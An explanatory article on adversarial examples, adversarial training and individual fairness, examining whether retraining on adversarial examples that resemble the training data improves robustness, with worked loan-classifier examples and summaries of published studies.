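# Retraining on adversarial examples that resemble the training data: effects on robustness and fairness

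## What are adversarial data augmentation, robust accuracy and individual fairness?

A machine-learning classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to an image or "approve" to a loan application. Developers build it by fitting its internal numbers, called parameters, to a training set of labelled examples. A classifier can score well on ordinary test data and still fail on inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail. In adversarial data augmentation, developers collect such altered inputs, label them, add them to the training set and train the classifier again. They hope the retrained classifier will label new inputs altered in this way correctly more often. Where the classifier makes decisions about people, they also hope it will stop giving different answers for people who differ only in sex, race or age.

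### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually slightly, so that a model gives a wrong or unfair output. Wrong outputs are part of the standard definition. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a modified test sample that causes a deployed model to misclassify or misbehave. Research on fairness testing borrowed the same techniques and added unfair outputs to the definition.

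*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual condition for calling x′ an adversarial example for a natural input x: the distance between them is at most some small number ε, and the model misclassifies x′. For images, the distance is often the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature. With ε = 8/255, an attacker may shift every pixel by up to 8 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Using this condition means assuming that such a small change doesn't alter the true class. That assumption is safe for a photograph of a cat but less safe for a loan record, because a modest fall in income can change whether the applicant really repays.

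A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an input. It usually also covers what the attacker wants (any error, or a particular one, such as malware passing as harmless) and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model and all its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most query the model and see its outputs. Carlini and colleagues argue that nobody can properly test a claim of robustness without a threat model, because either no experiment could refute the claim or a trivial one would. They concede that limits on the size of a change, such as ℓ∞ bounds, match real attacks poorly. For example, Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made these examples by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by optimisation.

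### The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent

Most research attacks do use optimisation. Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss, a number that is high when a model with parameters θ gives a low probability to the correct label y. Training holds the data fixed and changes θ to bring the loss down. An attack holds θ fixed and changes x to push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this in one step:

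x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L gives the rate at which the loss changes as each feature increases. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1, so every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that increases the loss.

For example, a bank might use a logistic classifier for loans with two features, income and debt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier computes a score z = 4 · income − 3 · debt − 0.5 and turns it into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The bank approves the loan when p is above 0.5. One applicant who repaid (y = 1) has income 0.6 and debt 0.5.

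1. The score is 2.4 − 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.4, so p ≈ 0.60 and the bank approves. The loss, −ln p, is about 0.51.
2. For a logistic classifier the gradient of the loss is (p − y) times the weights: −0.40 × (4, −3) ≈ (−1.61, 1.20). Its signs are (−1, +1).
3. With ε = 0.1 the new input is (0.6 − 0.1, 0.5 + 0.1) = (0.5, 0.6).
4. The new score is 2.0 − 1.8 − 0.5 = −0.3, so p ≈ 0.43. The loss has risen to about 0.85 and the bank refuses.

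Random noise of the same size would probably have failed. Both features can move by exactly 0.1 in four ways, which change the score by +0.7, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.7, and only the last turns the approval into a refusal. The attack's advantage over random noise grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if a linear model has n features whose weights average m in size, the attack can shift the score by εmn without moving any feature by more than ε. When they used FGSM with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered images and a neural network misclassified 89.4%.

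Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)))

Here xᵗ is the input after t steps, and Π is a projection that moves any feature outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge. With α = 0.04 the applicant's income goes from 0.60 to 0.56, then 0.52, then 0.48, which the projection returns to 0.50. Debt rises to 0.60 in the same way, so PGD ends at the same point as FGSM. The two agree because the gradient of a logistic classifier has the same signs everywhere, which makes a single FGSM step optimal. In a neural network the signs change from place to place, and PGD can adjust to this because it recomputes the gradient at every step, while FGSM computes it only once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points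 around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would rarely find a point with much higher loss.

### Static augmentation and online adversarial training

Once developers can produce adversarial examples, they can train on them in two ways. In static augmentation they train a model, freeze it, generate examples against the frozen copy, and then train again on the old data and the new examples together. If T is the original training set and A the set of generated examples, retraining minimises

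(sum over T of L(θ, x, y)) + (sum over A of L(θ, x′, y′))

and A stays the same from the first step of retraining to the last. Fairness testing offers a typical case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, set themselves the task of generating unfairly treated records for a trained model and then retraining on the original data plus those records. The arrangement is convenient, since developers can inspect, sort and discard examples before any retraining starts. But the examples expose the weaknesses of the frozen model, and the parameters begin to move away from that model with the first update.

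Online adversarial training generates new examples against the current model at every step. Mądry and colleagues gave it its usual mathematical form, a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes that the threat model permits, and E is the average over the process that produces the data. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts θ to keep the loss low even under this worst change. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each input in a small batch, replaces the inputs with the results, updates θ once and repeats this with the next batch. This takes more computing time than ordinary training. With ten PGD steps, each update needs about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

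Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a milder version that gave equal weight to the loss on clean inputs and the loss on fresh FGSM examples. Their network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. In both versions, each altered input keeps the label of its original, so the training labels rely on the assumption that small changes leave the true class unchanged.

Researchers use the word "augmentation" loosely. Vassilev and colleagues, for instance, describe online adversarial training as a method that "augments" the training data, so readers cannot tell from the word alone which procedure a paper used.

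### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. Clean accuracy is the same share with no attack. The attack must be stated because the measured figure can only be an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since a better attack might find errors that the first one missed. In the loan example, an attacker who tried only three of the four possible moves might have missed the damaging one and counted the applicant's approval as robust. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case can be computed in principle but is usually intractable in practice. Random testing is a poor substitute because if a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

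Researchers therefore try to agree on one strong attack. For images, they commonly use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled AutoAttack results for 98 adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. On average, the models classified 87.49% of clean images correctly and 53.44% under attack. The most robust model reached 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images, compared with 99.5% on clean images for the best ordinary model. Part of this gap in clean accuracy reflects differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary one of the same or a closely related architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points. A retraining method should therefore be judged on both clean and robust accuracy, since a gain in one can hide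 a loss in the other.

### Individual fairness

Individual fairness is the requirement that similar individuals receive similar predictions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, stated it as a Lipschitz condition, which is a limit on how fast a function's output may change as its input changes. Let M(u) be the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the possible outcomes for individual u. For every pair of individuals u and v,

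D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v)

where d measures how different the two people are for the task at hand and D measures how different their predicted outcomes are.

Suppose a woman and a man apply for a loan. Each earns 42,000 a year, owes 9,000 and has been with their current employer for six years. The classifier gives her a 0.55 chance of approval and him a 0.70 chance, so D, taken as the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences over the outcomes), is ½(0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. If sex has no bearing on creditworthiness, then d = 0, and the classifier violates the condition because D is greater than d. The condition also applies to people who are similar but not identical. If d puts a third applicant, who earns 40,000, at a distance of 0.05 from the woman, their chances of approval may differ by at most 0.05.

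Dwork and colleagues say that obtaining the metric d is one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and they imagine that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it. They also observe that a classifier which gives everyone the same probabilities always satisfies the condition, so individual fairness means little unless accuracy is also reported.

Most work on tabular data (records with named columns) compares an individual with a similar counterpart instead of using the metric. A similar counterpart is a copy of the individual's record that differs only in sensitive attributes such as sex, race or age. *RobustFair* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines, for each record v, the set I(v) of all records that share its non-sensitive values, with every possible combination of sensitive ones. With two sexes, five racial categories and nine age bands, I(v) has 90 members.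 A record is a discriminatory instance if changing only its sensitive attributes changes its prediction. In the example, the man's record is the woman's similar counterpart. If the bank approves everyone above 0.6, it refuses her and approves him, so her record is a discriminatory instance.

This version is much easier to check, and it requires no knowledge of who would have repaid. It is also narrower. If the bank lowered its cut-off to 0.5, both applicants would get their loans and the discriminatory instance would disappear, although the gap of 0.15 would remain. The test also never compares the woman with the applicant who earns 40,000. Non-sensitive columns can carry sensitive information too. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, gives the example of zip codes that correlate with ethnicity. A lender that penalises certain zip codes can still pass the counterpart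 test. Counterfactual fairness, another definition in the same survey, is instead based on what the whole record would have looked like if the sensitive attribute had been different. This requires a causal model of how the attribute affects the other columns.

Zhang and colleagues search for unfair predictions using gradients, much as FGSM does to find adversarial examples. They change a record's non-sensitive attributes until they reach a record whose prediction flips when its sensitive attributes change. This record is an adversarial example of unfairness, and developers can add it to the training set like any other adversarial example.

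### On-distribution and on-manifold inputs

Such a search can produce records that no real person would have. An input is on-distribution if it could plausibly have come from the process that produced the training data. A 19-year-old applicant with 25 years in the same job is not on-distribution, but checking that every column is within its permitted range will not catch this, because each value is ordinary by itself. Even a similar counterpart can be off-distribution. For example, changing only the sex in a record whose family-status column reads "wife" produces a male wife.

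"On-manifold" is a geometric version of the same idea. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, where nearly every point looks like static. Researchers assume that real images of digits occupy a much thinner surface, the manifold, along which a few properties such as slant and thickness vary. An on-manifold input lies on that surface. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) reported that ordinary adversarial examples left the manifold in its experiments, as many researchers had supposed, but that searching along the manifold also found adversarial examples, so a realistic input can still be misclassified. Goodfellow and colleagues had already remarked that most data augmentation uses changes expected in practice, such as shifting an image sideways, whereas adversarial training uses inputs unlikely to occur naturally.

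Nobody can observe the true distribution directly, and developers have only a sparse sample from it. The Census Income data, a common benchmark in fairness research, has 32,561 training records with 13 attributes each in the version that Zhang and colleagues use. If every attribute took only four values, there would be about 67 million possible records, some 2,000 for each one in the data, so a record's absence from the sample is only weak evidence that it is implausible. A lender's data is also incomplete, because it shows repayment only for people who received a loan from that lender. Any judgement that an input is on-distribution is therefore a comparison with the sample, or with a second model fitted to the sample.

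Li and colleagues use a comparison of this kind to choose generated records for retraining. They score each record for its resemblance to the training set and give priority to the closest ones, hoping that these are more accurate and less noisy. However, discarding the rest may remove records that look unlike the training data but expose real faults in the model.

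## Why prefer adversarial examples that resemble the training data?

Selecting adversarial examples by resemblance wastes some computation, because the developer generates many examples that go unused. Four arguments support doing it anyway. First, an example that closely resembles the training data is more likely to still fit the label of the original it was made from. Second, users will encounter failures on plausible inputs more often than failures on implausible ones. Third, fitting implausible inputs uses up a model's capacity and may lower its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Fourth, if the inputs that cause errors lie on the data manifold, removing those errors is the same as generalising better.

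### Does a close example keep its label?

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that inherited labels introduce errors even when the change to the input is small. Suppose every annotator would call an image a cat, and an attack alters it until one annotator in ten would call it a dog. "Cat" is still the best single label. But a training set full of such images labels all of them "cat", whereas annotators would have labelled a tenth of them differently. Dong and colleagues count this as 10% label noise. They also prove a lower bound on the noise. For a perturbation of radius ε, its leading term is

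(ε / 2) · (1 − q) · (σ / L)

Here q is the average probability that a label in the original data is right, L limits how fast the true label probabilities change between neighbouring inputs, and σ measures how sharply they curve. The bound therefore rises with the ambiguity of the original data and, at least while the radius is small, with the radius. The proof assumes an attack on an ideal classifier that predicts the true probabilities, and real classifiers add error terms.

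Their experiment used a fixed set of altered images, as static augmentation does. They took 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, altered each one against an adversarially trained network, and trained a new network on the results in the ordinary way. At a radius of 16/255 the new network overfitted, meaning its error on new data began to rise as training continued. Networks trained on the unaltered images or on images with random Gaussian noise did not overfit, even when the noise was at 80/255.

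The Gaussian result is a problem for filtering by resemblance. Images with heavy random noise look less like the training data than images attacked at 16/255, yet they did no comparable harm. Dong and colleagues argue that this is because random noise does not change the true label probabilities. Labels become wrong when an input moves towards another class, which can happen while the input still looks plausible. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* gives the example of a handwritten "5" that moves along the manifold until it becomes a "6". Similarly, halving the income of a loan applicant who repaid produces a record that looks ordinary but describes someone who might well default.

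The label argument therefore supports small changes to the original input. It supports resemblance to the training data as a whole only if the developer also checks that the nearest training records have the same label as the example. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) found that adversarial errors were closer to the decision boundary, on average, than typical samples. The correct label may be unclear for some of the examples that a plausibility filter favours.

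### Which failures will users meet?

Reliability engineers weight each failure by how often it will occur. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error of a network N as

G = sum over x of 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · Oₚ(x)

where f(x) is the correct label and 1[…] equals 1 when the network is wrong and 0 otherwise. Oₚ is the operational profile, the probability that input x comes up in use. They equate G with the probability of failure on demand, a reliability measure in the safety standard IEC 61508.

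Suppose a lender handles 100,000 applications a year and its classifier has two faults. One affects 1 applicant in 500 and causes 200 wrong decisions a year. The other occurs only with a combination of values that appears once in 10 million applications, or about once in a hundred years for this lender. If developers can repair only one, they should repair the more common fault.

This reasoning is sound but incomplete. A resemblance score measures closeness to the training data, which may differ from the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues list shifts in the data after deployment among the uncertainties developers face. If the lender starts advertising to students, it will receive applications unlike those in its records, and a filter built on those records will rate failures on the new applications as unimportant. G also counts all failures as equally bad, although one rare failure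 in a medical device could matter more than hundreds of common ones.

### Do implausible inputs cost capacity and accuracy?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest how robustness could use up capacity. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share directions. The features then interfere with one another. The interference is slight on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once, but an attacker can activate many interfering features together. In toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units, adversarial training reduced the number of features represented per dimension. If robustness requires less sharing, a robust network of a given size can represent fewer features.

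The evidence from real networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition in ResNet18, an image classifier, so they measured how accurately a second network could reconstruct its internal activity. The reconstruction was more accurate for more robust versions of ResNet18. They did not compare plausible with implausible training examples. Their result suggests that robustness in general involves a tradeoff, which gives no particular reason to prefer plausible examples.

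*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) traces a loss of accuracy more specifically to a robustness radius, r, that reaches across the boundary between classes. Suppose the data has only two possible inputs, equally common, with opposite labels and less than r apart. A classifier that labels both correctly must change its answer somewhere between them, so it isn't robust at either point. A classifier that gives both the same label is robust at one point and wrong at the other, so it does better on robustness at radius r even though it mislabels half the data. This happens whether or not the points within that radius are plausible.

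### Setting the radius by local data geometry

Chowdhury and Urner propose varying the radius with the data. For each training point x, let ρ(x) be the distance to the nearest training point with a different label. The developer draws new points at random from a ball of radius c · ρ(x) around x and gives them x's label. If c is at most ½, balls with different labels never overlap, so no point can be given two different labels.

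Their two-dimensional example has four points. On the left, (−1, 0.9) belongs to class 0 and (−1, 1.1) to class 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) belongs to class 0 and (1, 2) to class 1. The points on the left are only 0.2 apart, so no fixed radius above 0.1 suits all four. At a radius of 0.1, a horizontal boundary at height 1 counts as fully robust, although it runs needlessly close to the lower point on the right. With c = ½, the adaptive radius is 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right, so the boundary must rise to about 1.45 on the right, midway between the two classes.

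They also trained small neural networks on 1,000 points from each of five synthetic patterns, in which the data lie along curves in the plane. Augmentation added four random points for each original one. For these runs they set c to ⅔, which is above the value that rules out overlap. The percentages of misclassified points were:

| Pattern | No augmentation | Best fixed radius | Largest fixed radius tried | Adaptive radius |
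|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | 10.4 | 7.1 | 20.8 | 3.8 |
| S-figure | 4.4 | 1.6 | 21.0 | 1.7 |
| NNN | 21.2 | 9.5 | 37.1 | 4.0 |
| Circles | 1.3 | 0 | 16.3 | 0 |
| Boxes | 8.0 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 7.5 |

A large fixed radius was harmful on every pattern, and the adaptive radius matched or nearly matched the best fixed one without a search. On six small real datasets, the adaptive radius also had the lowest error or tied for it. Some of these differences rest on very few cases. For example, the drop in error from 18.5% to 7.4% on an immunotherapy dataset would fit a change from five errors to two among 27 test records.

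The evidence on robustness is weaker. Chowdhury and Urner tested ten random points around each input instead of running an attack, and random points seldom include the worst case. Even by this measure, networks without augmentation did better on the heart-disease and Parkinson's data. The method also depends on clean labels, since one mislabelled neighbour shrinks the radius ρ. In lending data that reflects past discrimination, two records that differ only in sex may carry opposite labels. The radius around each would then be too small to reach the other, and augmentation would not correct the difference.

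Most of the points added in the synthetic experiments lie off the curves, where no real data fall, yet they improved accuracy. Before augmentation, the decision boundary often ran close alongside the data because nothing in training had pushed it away. Implausible examples with correct labels can therefore be useful, provided that their distance from the original examples suits the local gap between classes.

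### Is removing on-manifold errors the same as generalising better?

Generalisation error is the probability of misclassifying a new input from the true distribution. If an adversarial example could have come from that distribution and keeps its true label, correcting the model's answer on it can only reduce this probability, though perhaps by very little. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* therefore treats on-manifold adversarial examples as generalisation errors.

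Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied data whose manifold they knew exactly: two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radius 1 for one class and 1.3 for the other. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million. They then ran PGD, projecting each point back onto its own sphere so that every result was a possible data point with its true label unchanged. This attack found errors. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

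An error rate too low to show up in 20 million trials was thus compatible with an error close to almost every point. Gilmer and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable on the spheres for any model that makes some errors. If a model misclassifies a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21. Reducing errors ten-thousandfold only doubles the distance. So on the spheres robustness and generalisation do go together, but a gain in robustness that an attacker would notice demands an improvement in accuracy far too small for an ordinary test set to register.

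It is unclear how far this carries over to real data. Gilmer and colleagues found that it fits MNIST poorly. They constructed a set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59, while an ordinary network with 0.7% error had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Robustness on MNIST could therefore improve a great deal with no gain in accuracy. Even on the spheres, a different learning method can avoid the problem. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a classifier that links points within a set distance of one another. Points on the inner sphere form one large cluster, points on the outer sphere stay isolated, and a small shift in a test point changes neither. The paper argues that this classifier needs only a modest amount of data to be nearly perfect on both natural and adversarial inputs.

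### Where do adversarial examples lie?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to real patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small permitted change to the input can reverse that correlation. To test whether such features exist, they gave each CIFAR-10 image a random target class, altered the image slightly until a standard network predicted that class, and relabelled it as that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the original test images, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% by guessing. In a harder version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so the visible content was consistently misleading, and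 the new network still classified 43.7% correctly.

The alterations must have carried real information about the classes, which makes it harder to say what counts as an implausible input. An altered image might combine the visible shape of a cat with the non-robust features of a dog. Both sets of features occur in real data, but almost never together. A resemblance score sensitive enough to detect this mismatch could exclude the images that show how much the network relies on non-robust features.

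Researchers dispute how much this theory explains. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist and cite adversarial examples constructed to avoid non-robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and so are less strange than they look. Gorton and Lewis attribute the relabelling result to superposition, arguing that the alterations encode interfering combinations of useful features.

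Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a newer account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as every possible input that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled it by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was confident. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. By a measure that counts the directions in which samples vary appreciably, a standard network's manifold for a class had about 3,060 dimensions, whereas the natural images of a class had about 10 (or about 20 by a second measure). A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, so a small change to an image is enough to enter it.

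Across 18 networks, Salvatore and colleagues found that higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions, though the most robust networks still had about 250. This is a correlation, and the causal argument rests on a simplified model in which the manifold is an ellipsoid. The sampling method may also inflate the count for fragile networks, because they become confident after a small change and their samples stay close to the random noise they started from. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist, as do Gorton and Lewis.

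### The case against filtering by resemblance

An attacker may use any input that the threat model permits, and most threat models limit the size of a change without requiring a plausible result. Attackers don't even have to look for strange inputs. In the experiments in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, ordinary gradient attacks left the manifold almost at right angles. Discarding off-manifold examples therefore removes from training the kind of input that the standard attack produces. If Salvatore and colleagues are right, the remaining examples cover a few dozen directions at most, and training on them does little to change the network's answers in the thousands of others.

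Plausibility also depends on who sends the inputs. The cropped and blurred phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe would look odd beside ordinary web pages, but they become part of the detector's input once attackers start sending them. In the lending example, an applicant who discovers the one-in-10-million fault can submit the values that trigger it every day, so its natural rarity no longer protects the lender.

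Filtering out implausible adversarial examples may also discard information about how a model treats plausible inputs. Suppose a linear classifier gives some weight to sex. Changing the sex column then shifts the score by the same amount in every record, so a 19-year-old with 25 years in the same job exposes the fault as clearly as a realistic applicant does. In a neural network, the shift varies between records, and an implausible record may reveal a flaw that affects no real applicant. Filtering therefore discards useful evidence when a model's faults on implausible inputs extend to plausible ones, and otherwise saves the developer from repairing faults that matter only to an attacker.

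A plausibility requirement can belong in the threat model when the deployed system enforces it. For example, a lender can refuse any application that lists more years of employment than the applicant's age allows, and an attacker must then work within that rule. But a similarity score used only to select training examples doesn't limit what anyone can submit after deployment.

### Reliability and security

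Reliability on plausible inputs depends on how often the model fails on the inputs it will normally receive, whereas security against an adversary depends on whether any permitted change makes it fail, even a change that would rarely occur by chance. The network that Gilmer and colleagues trained on the spheres was extremely reliable but offered almost no security.

Weighting failures by how often they occur in use and correcting errors on the data manifold both directly serve reliability, but neither gives much assurance against an attacker who can leave the manifold. Label noise and lost accuracy are concerns for both reliability and defence against attackers. However, they are reasons to limit how far an example moves towards another class, which a developer can do without checking whether the result looks like real data.

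Individual fairness shares something with each goal. Dwork and colleagues' condition covers every pair of individuals, so a single violation affecting an unusual applicant breaks it, even if the average rate of unfair decisions is low. But the condition applies only to people, so a record that no person could have does not break it. A developer who wants individual fairness therefore needs to find the worst cases among plausible records, including rare ones that a score based on closeness to the training data may rank last.

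## How is resemblance measured and used to choose examples?

A resemblance score is a number s(x′) that is higher when a candidate example x′ looks more like the training data. To retrain with such a score, a developer has to choose a measure, decide how to use the scores, and label every example added to the training set. A good choice at one step does not make up for a bad one at another. For example, a candidate with a high score may still make no sense to people, or it may make sense but have the wrong label.

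### Cosine similarity to cluster centroids

A clustering algorithm such as k-means divides the training data into groups of nearby points. The average of each group is its centroid. The cosine similarity between a candidate x′ and a centroid c is

cos(x′, c) = (x′ · c) / (‖x′‖ ‖c‖)

where x′ · c multiplies the two vectors feature by feature and adds up the results, and ‖x′‖ is the length of x′. The score is the highest cosine over all centroids. It is quick to compute, because a few dozen centroids stand in for the whole training set.

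Cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, not their lengths. Suppose income and debt are on a scale from 0 to 1 and the centroid is (0.6, 0.8). The candidate (6, 8) has ten times the centroid's income and debt, far off the scale, but its cosine is (3.6 + 6.4) / (10 × 1) = 1, the highest possible score. The candidate (0.8, 0.6) is only 0.28 away from the centroid but scores 0.96. A range check would remove (6, 8) but not (0.06, 0.08), an applicant with almost no income or debt who also scores 1.

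Cosine similarity also depends on the units of each column. If an applicant's income is 42,000 and years in the job are 6, changing the 6 to 60 lowers the cosine by less than one part in a million. Developers usually correct for this by rescaling every column around its average, but the angles are then measured from the average applicant. Two applicants at (0.01, 0.01) and (−0.01, −0.01) on the rescaled columns are nearly identical, yet their cosine is −1, the lowest possible.

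A centroid may also resemble no real data point. For example, Gilmer and colleagues studied classes that lie on concentric spheres. The average of each class is the centre, where there is no data and cosine similarity is undefined.

### Nearest neighbours and density estimates

A developer can instead measure the distance from the candidate to the closest record t in the training set T:

d(x′) = min over t in T of ‖x′ − t‖

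A resemblance score such as 1 / (1 + d) is higher when the distance d is smaller. For categorical columns, the usual distance is the normalised Hamming distance, the share of columns in which two records differ.

This measure catches (6, 8), but it is not very informative for a typical adversarial example. An attack that moves a training image by at most ε leaves it close to the original, so the score mostly reflects ε. Hamming distance also treats all changes to a column alike. Changing a 19-year-old's record to show 25 years in the same job alters one of 13 columns, so the distance is about 0.08, the same as for a harmless change to one column. The measure also counts every training record equally, so anything near a data-entry error gets a high score.

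A synthetic record can also be too close to a real one. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) uses the distance to the nearest real record in a privacy penalty, because a near copy could expose the person it describes.

A density estimate averages over many neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to a single bad record. A kernel density estimate is, up to a constant,

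p(x′) = (1/n) · sum over t in T of exp(−‖x′ − t‖² / 2h²)

where n is the number of training records and h, the bandwidth, sets how far each record's influence reaches. The result depends heavily on h. If the training values are 0 and 1 and the candidate is 0.5, the sum gives about 0.000004 with h = 0.1 and 0.61 with h = 0.5. With hundreds of features, nearly every region is empty and no bandwidth works well.

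High density also doesn't reliably show that a point is typical when the data has many dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 784 dimensions, the density peaks at the mean, but almost all samples lie about 28 units away from it. A blurred average of all digits could therefore have a higher density than any real digit.

### Variational autoencoders

To measure how closely an image resembles the training data, researchers often train a generative model, such as a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder compresses an input into a short vector, the latent code, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the input from that code. A VAE trained on a classifier's training data usually rebuilds similar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly.

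Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a VAE to check the output of three programs that generate tests for image classifiers. The VAE's decoder returns a mean and a spread for every pixel, and the score is the probability density of the input image under these values. To set a threshold on this score, they paired each dataset with a second one of obviously different images. They paired MNIST with images of clothing, and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street, with the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They chose the threshold that best separated the two datasets by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged images that are invalid with the share of invalid images caught. The F-measure reached 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN.

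On average, the VAE rejected 42% of the generated tests across eight classifiers. The three programs differed widely:

- DeepConcolic, which adapts a search technique from ordinary software testing, produced no image that passed.
- DLFuzz adds slight noise to an image. The VAE rejected 36% to 46% of its tests for three MNIST classifiers, under 1% for a fourth, and 9% to 20% for the SVHN classifiers.
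- DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers parts of the image. On MNIST, over 90% of the tests made with its occlusion setting failed, but under 1% of those made with its blackout setting did.

Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a generative model that computes the density of an image pixel by pixel. It separated digits from clothing as well as the VAE had, with an F-measure of 0.99. But it rejected every DLFuzz test on MNIST, including those for the fourth classifier, nearly all of which the VAE had accepted. It also accepted more of DeepXplore's tests than the VAE did. So two models that both separate digits from clothing almost perfectly can still give different results on slightly noisy digits, which are much closer to the adversarial examples a developer has to sort. The 42% therefore depends on the particular VAE and its threshold as much as on the tests.

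The density a generative model assigns to an image can be a poor measure of how closely the image resembles the training data. Dola and colleagues cite earlier work in which a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher densities to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. They chose MNIST and SVHN partly because models trained on those datasets don't have this problem, so their results may make the method look better than it is.

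### Out-of-distribution detectors and discriminators

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs that differ from the training data, often using the classifier itself. The simplest score is the classifier's highest output probability:

s(x′) = max over classes k of pₖ(x′)

Other detectors measure how far an input's internal features are from those of each class. The classifier's highest class probability is a bad score for adversarial examples, because an attack can continue past the decision boundary until the classifier assigns high probability to the wrong class. The strongest attacks would then score highest, whatever they look like.

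Measuring resemblance by a network's internal features also has problems. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) recorded which connections in an image classifier contributed strongly for each class. In the network InceptionV3, a measure of the separation between classes fell from 0.365 on ordinary photographs to 0.064 on paintings, toys and other stylised versions of the same classes. The stylised inputs often lay near the patterns the network had learned for the real classes, and they suggest that scoring a finished network may not be enough to detect such inputs reliably. However, they did not test a detector, and a drawing of a penguin arguably should lie near the pattern learned for penguins.

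Dola and colleagues' results on neuron coverage also suggest that a network's internal activity is a poor way to tell valid inputs from invalid ones. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that a set of tests activates. In 72% of their comparisons, which also used several finer versions of this measure, the tests rejected as invalid had at least as much coverage as the accepted ones.

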